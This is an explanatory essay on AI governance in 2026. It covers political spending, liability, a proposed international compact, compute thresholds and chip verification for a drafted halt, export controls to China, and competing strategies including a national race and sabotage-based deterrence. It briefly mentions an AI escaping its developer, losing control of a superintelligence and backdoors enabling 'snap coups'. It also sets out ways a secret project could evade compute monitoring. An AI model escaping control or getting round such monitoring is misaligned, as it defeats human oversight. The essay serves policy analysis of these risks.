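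OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman has also said that he agrees with Amodei about the need to pace frontier AI development, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. The two positions are compatible if people stay closely involved in the automated research. But the announced date gives OpenAI a reason to oppose any limit that would make it late, and gives its rivals a reason to get there first. If OpenAI meets its target, legislators have about 16 months to bring rules on AI that builds AI into force first, whereas the EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act.

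### Political spending

In August 2025, investors and executives from the AI industry set up Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They wanted one light federal law to replace state AI laws. Groups that favour stricter rules then raised their own money, some of it also from the AI industry. Anthropic gave about $40 million to organisations linked to one of their networks, Public First, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli news article based on Politico's reporting.

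Gage (2026) calculates in *The AI Factions* that by 6 November 2026 the groups on the industry's side had spent $27.9 million on the elections and those on the other side had spent $44.4 million. Two of the pro-regulation groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, all of whom lost. An analysis by The Intercept, summarised in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), found that the two biggest AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

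These results don't show that regulation has become a winning cause or that politicians no longer fear the industry's money. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and many of those 11 candidates might have lost anyway. In the clearest contest over AI, the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York, Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act, lost even though supporters of regulation spent $19 million on him and opponents spent only $8 million. That makes it hard to know how much money mattered in the other races.

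The public's views are also less clear than the results suggest. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races. Data centres lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and HR NEWS attributes that backlash more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about AI. People who vote against a data centre in their county may have no opinion about a treaty with China, but their votes could still slow AI down. Goldman Sachs warned investors that moratoriums might affect about 45 percent of planned growth in American data-centre capacity.

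### Lawsuits and investigations

Courts can put pressure on companies without a new law. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The FTC wants to limit state AI laws, but it is also investigating whether OpenAI and Anthropic have broken federal consumer-protection law.

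Such lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, and the threat of damages gives executives a reason to delay that shareholders will accept. Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would go further by making developers liable when an AI does something that would be illegal for a person.

Liability works less well for the largest dangers, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose that a company worth $1 trillion is considering a project with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is

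0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

but the most the company can expect to pay is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

If the project would earn $50 billion, it is profitable for the company but very bad for everyone else. Nobody could sue if the disaster killed everybody. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation, without shielding companies from lawsuits merely because they comply with the rules. This is sensible because damages can deter accidents on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, but preventing a catastrophe requires a rule that applies beforehand.

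### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on the principle that people must always keep control of AI. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to sign a "Manchester Compact" at the summit Britain will host on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public good. None of these would restrict how powerful AI may become.

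Trump is the most obvious obstacle. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). China's attitude to the compact is unknown, but its leaders have rejected Amodei's proposals as a Cold War tactic.

Even so, some agreement is fairly likely if past meetings are a guide. The G20 adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019, and *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) found no language of competition or rivalry about AI governance in 71 of the group's official documents from 2016 to 2024. In 2023 Britain persuaded 28 countries, including the US and China, to sign a declaration about AI risks at Bletchley Park, though binding regulation wasn't among the aims (Star Tribune, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*).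 Because these governments have signed general principles before, another set would be little evidence that a halt is closer.

Turobov, a political scientist at Cambridge, gives such texts more weight. In *Beyond the AI arms race* (2026), he argues that voluntary principles become the standard for judging later proposals, and that countries can cooperate under different rules if those rules achieve the same thing. The claim about different rules seems right for explaining an AI's decision to the person it affects. It is harder to apply to a halt, where one country's weak inspections could let a forbidden project through and endanger all the other countries.

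The compact could still help with the step in the backcast where negotiators agree on what to forbid and how to measure it. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and officials could use them to compare tests long before they agreed on any limit. The American equivalent has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. Amodei suggests that this agency might set the safety thresholds for American companies. Congress could expand it through an ordinary budget, without waiting for a summit or a treaty.

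The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham admits the world can't wait until the summit to act. The summit is only four months before OpenAI's target date.

### Two readings of 2026

Optimists can point out how quickly the range of acceptable proposals has grown. Amodei was asking for disclosure in June 2025, and by November 2026 he wanted regulators to be able to block the training of dangerous models. The Hugging Face attack, an election in which candidates campaigned on AI, and the decision to rewrite the leading House bill in favour of the states all came between those dates. If incidents and public concern can widen the range this much in 17 months, a worse incident might make a halt negotiable.

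Pessimists can point out that none of this has yet stopped a training run. The EU postponed its rules, Colorado replaced its law before a court ruled, and New York removed a ban on dangerous releases from its law before the law took effect. The White House accord is voluntary, and companies have weakened their promises to pause. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled in a year. On this reading, public concern leads to announcements that are later weakened by delay, lobbying and competition.

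Both readings predict more hearings, speeches and voluntary agreements, so those won't help decide between them. The useful evidence is whether anyone accepts a binding rule that puts them at a disadvantage.

| When | What would favour the optimists | What would favour the pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Anthropic extends its delay if its safety work is unfinished | It starts training anyway because a rival has moved ahead |
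| During 2027 | AI companies lobby for a specific bill that lets regulators block their models | They praise regulation in general and oppose each strong bill |
| During 2027 | Congress passes a mandatory waiting period or a power to suspend training | Congress passes only disclosure rules, or overrides stricter state laws |
| November 2027 | The G20 agrees on shared tests and outside checks, with the US and China taking part | It adopts principles with no means of checking them |
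| December 2027 | The EU's high-risk duties begin on the new date | The EU postpones them again |
| After the next serious incident | Governments adopt limits that remain when attention fades | Companies make voluntary promises and later weaken them |

Some rows are stronger evidence than others. Companies' support for a specific bill would be strong evidence, because it would show that they want limits on themselves as well as on their rivals. The European date matters less, since the high-risk rules have little to do with superintelligence. A presidential veto would be the most ambiguous result, because it would mean that public concern had persuaded Congress but not the president, the one person who could negotiate a halt with Xi. The next president takes office in January 2029, ten months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have automated its researchers.

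## Control of computing power as a step

Many plans for restraining AI include a step in which governments take control of compute, because chips are easier to count and withhold than talent or ideas. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A few factories make nearly all high-end chips, using memory and lithography machines from a handful of suppliers. But once a model is trained, a few chips are enough to run it. Controlling compute is therefore much better at preventing a dangerous model than at containing one that already exists.

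### The limits in the proposed halt

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a run needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train without permission.

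The ceiling is slightly lower than the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of its time. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 operations.

Other advocates of a limit would set it much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Four of them name a ceiling, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27, so supporters of a compute cap can differ a thousandfold on how much it should allow.

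A ceiling on training is useless if nobody can find the chips, so the agreement also limits how many can be together without monitoring. The unit is the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a facility that inspectors can visit. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at most, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. Running flat out, they would reach the monitored threshold in

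10^22 / (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week. Reaching the ceiling of 10^24 would take a hundred times as long, which is two years at full speed and four at half speed, a more realistic rate. Someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could break the rules, but only slowly.

### What governments could do now

Members would have 120 days to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. They would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Some of these steps require only willing governments, but others require tools that don't exist yet.

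| Task | What governments could do now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Locate existing chips | Declare the large data centres, most of which intelligence agencies probably know about | A reliable way to find smuggled chips and small clusters |
| Track new chips | Count them at the few factories that make them and follow each shipment | Mainly legal powers and the cooperation of chipmakers |
| Check what chips are doing | Station inspectors in data centres, or switch the chips off and let the other side confirm it | Tamper-resistant devices on the chips that could replace most inspections |
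| Stop forbidden research | Interview researchers and protect whistleblowers | A way to rule out a secret state programme |
| Contain a dangerous model after training | Very little | Proof that nobody has kept a copy |

Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, and would reduce inspections as on-chip devices improved. Remote methods won't remove the need to find the chips first, because an owner whose chips are hidden can decline to install the monitoring software. Registering only new chips wouldn't be enough either. Even if new chips soon outnumbered old ones, there could still be enough unregistered old chips for a secret project.

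The simplest way to verify a halt is to switch chips off, but Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also stop people from using existing AI. Governments could therefore verify a crude halt today, but it would be very disruptive. Better technology would mainly make the halt less disruptive and less intrusive, and so easier to accept.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Under START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years, and both sides had decades of experience in monitoring each other's missiles. Governments would also have to convince each other that they were hiding nothing at military sites. The research ban is even harder to verify, although the number of people to watch is manageable. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute. That advantage would disappear if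 AI could do the research.

### How long a fixed limit would work

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, a run of size *C* in *t* years will match a run today of size

*C* × *g*^*t*.

With the threefold annual fall that Scher and colleagues assume, a legal run of 10^24 operations in four years would match one today of

10^24 × 3^4 ≈ 8 × 10^25.

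To hold ability constant, negotiators would have to cut the ceiling to about 1.2 × 10^22 over the same four years, almost to the level where monitoring now begins.

A threefold fall is near the low end of recent estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on research from 2024. Barnett (August 2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds a median of about 10, but its results range from 2 to 400, and it describes the method as quite unreliable.

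The last column below shows how soon a cluster of 16 H100s could become a serious problem. Running at half speed for a year, the cluster performs about 2.5 × 10^23 operations. The column gives the number of years until that would be enough to match what a run of 10^26 operations achieves today, the size at which California's law on frontier AI applies.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | A 10^24 run in four years would match a run today of | Years until 16 H100s could match a 10^26 run today |
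|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 × 10^25 | 8.6 |
| 3-fold | 8 × 10^25 | 5.5 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.3 |
| 10-fold | 10^28 | 2.6 |
| 60-fold | 1.3 × 10^31 | 1.5 |

These figures assume that progress would continue at the same rate during a halt and would help small runs as much as large ones. Both assumptions may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as runs get larger. Much of this progress may therefore have come from developers using more compute each year, which a halt would prevent. If so, the table overstates what small clusters could do during a halt.

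An average rate of algorithmic progress can hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about 7, which equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate of threefold per year. Another invention like that could make a safe compute ceiling unsafe before negotiators had time to lower it.

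Under the draft agreement's emergency procedure, the director of its technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the US and China approved it. This is faster than negotiating a new treaty but weaker than the Montreal Protocol's voting rule, because either country could block a cut that hurt it. The agreement's other protection is its ban on research. Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would need a ban of this kind, but the ban is the hardest part of the agreement to verify.

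### More chips, scattered training and downloadable models

By January 2026 the world had AI computing capacity equivalent to more than 15 million H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

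If governments had found 99 percent of the chips that existed in January, the missing 1 percent would still have been equal to 150,000 H100s. Those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 16 days if they were in one place and running at half speed. Hiding that many chips in one building would be difficult because of the electricity they use, but inspectors would still need to find nearly all the chips.

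Delay makes computing power harder to control. Suppose the stock of hidden chips grows as fast as the market, by a factor of 2.5 each year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. A secret project's effective computing power would then grow by a factor of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 each year, or about 56 in two years.

The chips are still concentrated in large data centres, which helps inspectors. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. Companies build large sites because training is easier when the chips are close together.

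Developers are also learning to train a model across many sites. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, costing about $50 million in total, could perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks at half their maximum speed if they could work together efficiently. Over ordinary internet connections, they can't yet do this without losing a lot of speed. The draft agreement forbids owners to link small clusters in this way. It also limits the memory each cluster may have, which makes the technique less useful. Barnett suggests that if these rules failed, the size limit could be lowered or internet providers could look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled operator might evade detection.

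Downloadable models are a bigger gap. The best ones take up about 1,000 gigabytes, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so an unmonitored cluster could hold one. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think current models are safe enough to keep using. Their plan would fail if somebody released a model that could do dangerous AI research by itself. Governments would then have to monitor every small cluster in the world, and they couldn't prove to each other that no copies remained, even if the developer deleted the model.

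Barnett sorts these threats by whether people could undo them. A government that refuses inspectors can change its mind, but recovering widely scattered chips would be difficult, and undoing algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible.

### American chip exports to China

The US already controls compute in one way, by restricting what China may buy. It introduced limits on advanced AI chips in 2022 and loosened them after Trump agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials began judging each application to export such chips separately instead of presuming they would refuse it. A chip's sales to China may not exceed half its US sales, a laboratory in the US must test the chips,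 and buyers must screen remote users. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to sell to China, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, although in January 2025 the Pentagon had listed the company as linked to China's military.

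Beijing then kept most of the chips out, and wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic ones. In August it began admitting small numbers of H200s, but Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, without explaining why.

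The day before, the US had announced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries, a common way round the controls. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is far too loose for a halt, because that many H100s running at half speed could perform 10^24 operations in about a month. The rule also requires licences for shipments of some chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

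Enforcement depends mostly on paperwork about who the customers are, and it has failed to stop some chips from being diverted. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to members of Congress on 1 December that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which Huang had previously denied. Meeks added that Huang did not specifically say the chips were Nvidia's.

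Congress may now tighten the rules. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that a House committee voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill that would let Congress block individual licences. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* describes two other bills, one to require location tracking in advanced chips and one to press allies to stop servicing China's chip-making machines. Location tracking would be useful for a halt, because inspectors would need it too. The bill on servicing machines would slow China down but would not help with verification.

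### Do export controls help or hurt an agreement?

People who favour controls see them as leverage. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes giving technical help to countries that sign an agreement on AI and cutting off the others' access to high-end chips. Scher and colleagues' draft also denies chips to countries that don't join. A government can make that threat only if it already controls who gets chips, and the US is getting practice at this under the current rules.

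The usual objection is that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, a protected home market in which to improve its chips. If China no longer needed foreign chips, it would not fear losing them, and the supply chain would no longer depend on a few places that everyone can monitor. Controls also cause resentment. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

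The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are a problem for both sides' arguments. Beijing turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell, so selling more wouldn't necessarily keep China dependent on American suppliers, and withholding H200s is a weaker threat than advocates of leverage suppose. China may want independence partly because of the controls imposed since 2022, in which case it might be too late to change that by lifting them now.

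A separate Chinese chip industry would be a serious problem for a coalition that tried to enforce a halt without China, because denying chips would be the coalition's main tool. It would matter much less if China had joined the halt, because Chinese chip factories are large and hard to hide, and inspectors could count their output as they would count Taiwan's.

Smuggling hurts both paths. Smuggled chips leave no sales records, so inspectors would find them the hardest to locate later. A licensed sale gives China more compute but creates a record of who bought the chips. A strict ban that leaks could be worse for a future halt than a smaller number of legal sales with location tracking.

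Controls would also give the US more leverage if China knew what would end them. The January rule is meant to maintain American "technological superiority", and it has no provision for easing China's access in return for accepting inspections. If Chinese leaders conclude that the US will restrict them whatever they do, they have no reason to offer anything. Washington could keep the controls while stating publicly that it would relax them for chips in jointly monitored data centres.

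### Who would get the chips

Each path distributes compute differently, and governments and companies will judge it partly by their own share.

| Path | Who keeps or gains access | Who loses access | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls without a halt | American companies and approved foreign buyers | Chinese companies, and foreign data centres that serve them | Chipmakers and the countries where Chinese companies rent chips |
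| A halt enforced by a coalition without China | Members, for running existing models | China and other non-members; members' own frontier developers | The countries that make chips and the machines for producing them |
| A halt led by the US and China | All members, for running existing models | Frontier developers everywhere; countries that refuse to join | Both governments, with practical cooperation from Taiwan |
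| No controls | Anyone who can pay | Those who can't | Nobody's |

Chipmakers have much more to lose from a halt than from export controls. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about 2 percent of its revenue. A halt would remove one of the main reasons to buy new chips. Companies that own large data centres could still sell access to existing models but would lose the return they expected from training better ones. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could, if necessary, force these companies to sell it their chips, which would soften their opposition at the taxpayer's expense.

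Smaller countries would have little say, since only the US and China would start with a veto. Most of them can't train frontier models, so the ceiling would affect them little. They would care more about whether they could still get chips for hospitals, businesses and research. The draft denies chips to countries outside the agreement, which gives them a strong reason to join, but a guaranteed supply for permitted uses would make them more willing to cooperate with inspectors after joining.

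Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China doesn't recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's nuclear arrangements as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors.

Besides preserving the American lead, a halt would give China a second reason to hesitate. It would restrict training but let owners keep running existing models, so the country with more chips would continue to get more out of AI. If Chinese leaders thought a halt would make their present chip shortage permanent, they would probably ask for more chips as a condition of agreeing.

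The US could supply China with extra chips at less risk under a halt than it can today, because China couldn't legally use them to train a frontier model. But China would still have the chips if the agreement collapsed, and 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than a month. American negotiators would therefore want to deliver the chips in stages, as inspections succeeded, and only to sites that the agreement's other members could disable.

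## How the main proposed end-states fare

A government could use controls on chips to enforce a halt on everyone, including itself, or to hold back its rivals while it raced ahead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four responses to advanced AI: an international halt, an American national project that wins the race, a standoff in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI, and light regulation, which some people hope to make safe with better defences. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also drafted the verified halt. For each proposal we can ask which steps it requires, who can take them, which step is weakest, whether the result would last, and how it would end.

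### An Off Switch before a halt

Barnett and Scher accept that governments don't want a halt yet, so their main request is to preserve the option of one. They call this an *Off Switch*, meaning the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to stop dangerous AI development and use everywhere, for decades if necessary. Governments would build it before agreeing to use it.

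People can support an Off Switch for different reasons. An official who dismisses fears of extinction may still want to know where the chips are, keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and be able to shut down an AI that has escaped from its developer. Building the switch early is also a good use of what Gilabert calls dynamic power, because training inspectors can take longer than it takes leaders to change their minds.

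The first version of a system for halting AI development could be purely American. It would need a law authorising someone to order a shutdown, a clear chain of command, tests that show when a model is dangerous, and a way to confirm that data centre operators have complied. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether a president who wanted to halt AI development tomorrow could do so. An international version would need similar arrangements in every country with many AI chips, as well as inspections. Governments could take most of these steps after building some capacity.

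Barnett and Scher expect that if governments used the switch, up to three stages would follow: emergency measures against an immediate threat, a pause of months or years, and a moratorium that could last decades. The pause might begin in the United States alone, as Lifland proposes.

A government that has an Off Switch may still not use it in time. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, when the driver knows the edge is getting closer but can't see where it is. Scher uses this to argue for stopping soon, but a government that is confident it can halt development may let it continue a little longer. Halting over a false alarm would be expensive and would make the next halt harder to order. And once dangerous models can run on a few untracked chips, no authority can switch them all off.

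### From a joint declaration to a halt

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues goes further, because its members would actually stop advancing AI. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. The US would give up its lead, inspections might expose sensitive information, industry and investors would lose money, and everyone would miss some of the benefits of better AI. They argue that leaders who believed in even a 10 percent chance of extinction would accept these drawbacks, since governments already impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent far smaller risks.

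An agreement between the United States and China wouldn't be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal without global enforcement would hold only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore have to bring in or restrain everybody else. That would probably be easier than reaching their own agreement, because few governments could defy both of them and manage without access to chips.

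An appendix to the agreement describes how it might come about in six stages. Scher and colleagues present these as a hypothetical scenario and not as a recommendation:

1. American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Both countries start tracking chips and researching verification.
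2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other in confidence each year about their most consequential AI systems and where their data centres are, and give notice of very large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits on training and research, and test ways to check what chips are doing.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time to work on making superintelligence safe, and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.
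6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

A list like this is a path only if each stage helps to bring about the next. The early stages do this fairly well on the technical side, because inspectors in stage three could check the data-centre declarations made in stage two. The US-China incident channel fits somewhere in the first two stages. But nothing in those stages would obviously persuade a government that shares information about its training runs to stop them. Scher and colleagues expect political will to grow as leaders learn more about the danger. If it doesn't, the two countries could complete the second stage and go no further.

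Past treaties give limited reassurance. In the talk, Scher points out that governments own the nuclear weapons they agree to limit, while private companies build AI, and that few people yet see AI as a danger the way they do chemical weapons. The market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed to restrict them, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in August 2025. Scher doesn't treat these figures as directly comparable, but guesses that the AI industry is about 30 times larger than the CFC market was.

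### Would the halt last, and how would it end?

The draft agreement has no expiry date, but a member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members would normally try sanctions and other peaceful pressure first. As a last resort they could take what the draft calls "protective actions", such as cyberattacks, seizing chips or air strikes.

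Scher and colleagues admit that such terms are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues mention stronger arrangements that negotiators could add, such as letting the US and China each install a device that could permanently shut down the other's chips, or putting important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Without such arrangements, a superpower that decided to leave might break its promise to surrender its chips. The other members would then have to threaten a nuclear-armed state with attack, and it might not believe them.

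The other main objection is that the halt has no exit plan. In *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion*, Parikh lists a way out among the conditions for a successful pause, one that lets people go on to build safe and powerful AI, share its benefits widely, and avoid upsetting relations between states. Critics who prefer slow, supervised development say the MIRI agreement would make this harder because its ban on much AI research would also slow the safety research that is supposed to end the halt. The longer the halt lasted, the more chances governments would have to abandon it.

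Defenders of the agreement answer that it creates a body with the power to relax the rules, and that people who know more will be better able to decide how. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for doing so. Researchers in *alignment*, the study of how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, would need to have solved problems for years and to agree on methods that work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored development project.

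This reply shows that the agreement has a procedure for ending the halt, but not that researchers could meet the conditions while the halt lasted. The disagreement depends on whether AI somewhat more advanced than today's could safely do much of the alignment research. Critics think it could, so a near-total ban would give up valuable help. Scher and colleagues doubt it, because an AI weak enough to be safe may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and one strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. If they are right, the ban gives up little useful help. In either case, a halt mainly provides time, and Barnett and Scher themselves list "not a complete strategy" among its disadvantages.

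### A national project that wins the race

In the second proposal, the US government takes control of American AI development or backs one company. It keeps chips and secrets from rivals, uses AI to speed up AI research, and builds superintelligence first. The US would then have a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough military, technological or economic superiority that no other country could resist it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains that a country in this position could stop every other AI programme by threats or military action.

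Barnett and Scher base this scenario on the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and on an essay that Amodei published in 2024, two years before he called for a slower pace. The argument for such a project is that somebody will build superintelligence and China might refuse to stop or might cheat, so it is safer for a democracy to build it first, with time to spare. A single project would also make it easier to apply safeguards and to stop dangerous models from spreading. Unlike a halt, it doesn't require a rival's consent. Cost probably wouldn't prevent it either, since the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years.

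Barnett and Scher list seven challenges. The project would have to

- stay ahead of China;
- keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and hostile states;
- avoid a war, or sabotage that stops its progress;
- find enough chips, and methods that keep improving, to reach superintelligence;
- control the superintelligence it built;
- turn that superintelligence into a decisive advantage, which might mean overcoming other countries' nuclear deterrents;
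- prevent an abuse of power at home, and still be politically able to use what it had built.

Failure at any one of the seven challenges would defeat the project's purpose. If the project had a 95 percent chance of meeting each challenge, given that it had met the earlier ones, the chance of meeting all seven would be 0.95^7, or about 70 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 21 percent. These figures are only illustrations, and the conditional probabilities are hard to estimate because the challenges interact. For example, working faster protects the lead but leaves less time to learn how to control the AI, and tighter secrecy stops leaks but may frighten China into attacking. But a superintelligence that people controlled could probably help with the remaining challenges.

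The failures also differ in severity. If AI stops improving for lack of chips, the US has wasted a lot of money, but if the project loses control of a superintelligence, everyone may die. Keeping control is the weakest step. Barnett and Scher argue that noticing and solving safety problems both require going slowly, so a racing project could solve only the easiest ones. Supporters who expect alignment to be fairly easy can reasonably reply that there may be no harder problems to solve.

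This weakness differs from the main obstacle to a halt, which is that two governments could agree to one but don't want to. A government that builds a superintelligence may want to control it but, as far as anyone knows today, would lack the skill. Safely lifting a halt would eventually require the same skill, but researchers would have longer to acquire it.

If the project succeeded, the result might last indefinitely, which is part of the danger. Katzke and Futerman's worry about the people in charge applies, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also raises the possibility of "snap coups" by an engineer or a hacker who had hidden a backdoor in the system. A permanent tyranny would not meet Katzke and Bullock's requirement that an endgame keep humanity's options open.

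Barnett and Scher say that after victory the project should try to stabilise the world and then give humanity time to reflect on its future, but they do not say how. They also suggest two ways to make the project less dangerous. It could aim for one particular strategic capability, which might not require a superintelligence, or it could change course and use its position to organise a halt. A halt would be simpler at home because there would be fewer developers to stop. But the project's leaders would have to give up power when they had the most, and the race might already have made China unwilling to trust them.

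### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a "Multipolar Strategy" that adapts Cold War ideas to AI. It has three parts: deterrence, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, and keeping each country economically and militarily strong, for example by making its own chips and drones. The deterrent is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching a decisive advantage would sabotage the rival's project, and fear of sabotage would keep each side from seeking such an advantage.

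Sabotage could begin with a cyberattack or the corruption of a model during training. In more extreme cases, a country could destroy data centres or chip factories. This approach is attractive because it requires no treaty or trust, since each state only has to act in its own interest. Something like this might even develop by default if AI projects remain easy to disrupt.

It works only if rivals can see each other's projects and can reach them. The *breakout time* is how long a country needs to get from a tolerated level of AI to one that its rivals can no longer stop. Deterrence requires that

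time to detect + time to decide + time to sabotage < breakout time.

Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to break out. If a rival takes four months to find it through spying, two months to decide what to do, and one month to sabotage it, the rival stops the project with five months to spare. Now suppose better algorithms let the same chips do the work in a third of the time. Breakout takes four months, so the project succeeds three months before the sabotage would have happened, even though the rival's spies and saboteurs are as good as before.

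Keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage is just as awkward. Barnett and Scher point out that a project would need security good enough to stop terrorists from stealing the model, but weak enough for a rival government to spy on the project and damage it. Companies are trying to improve their security against everyone, and most people who worry about AI want them to. Repeated sabotage might also stop working, because each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can fix.

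The threat must also be clear and believable. Governments would need to agree, at least tacitly, on a line that others must not cross, and be able to tell when someone had crossed it. That is difficult if the line is an ability that a model acquires during training inside a closed building. Sabotage has precedents, such as Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. But Germany was a wartime enemy and Iran was a much weaker state. It is less certain that an American president would destroy a Chinese data centre, or that China would respond only in kind.

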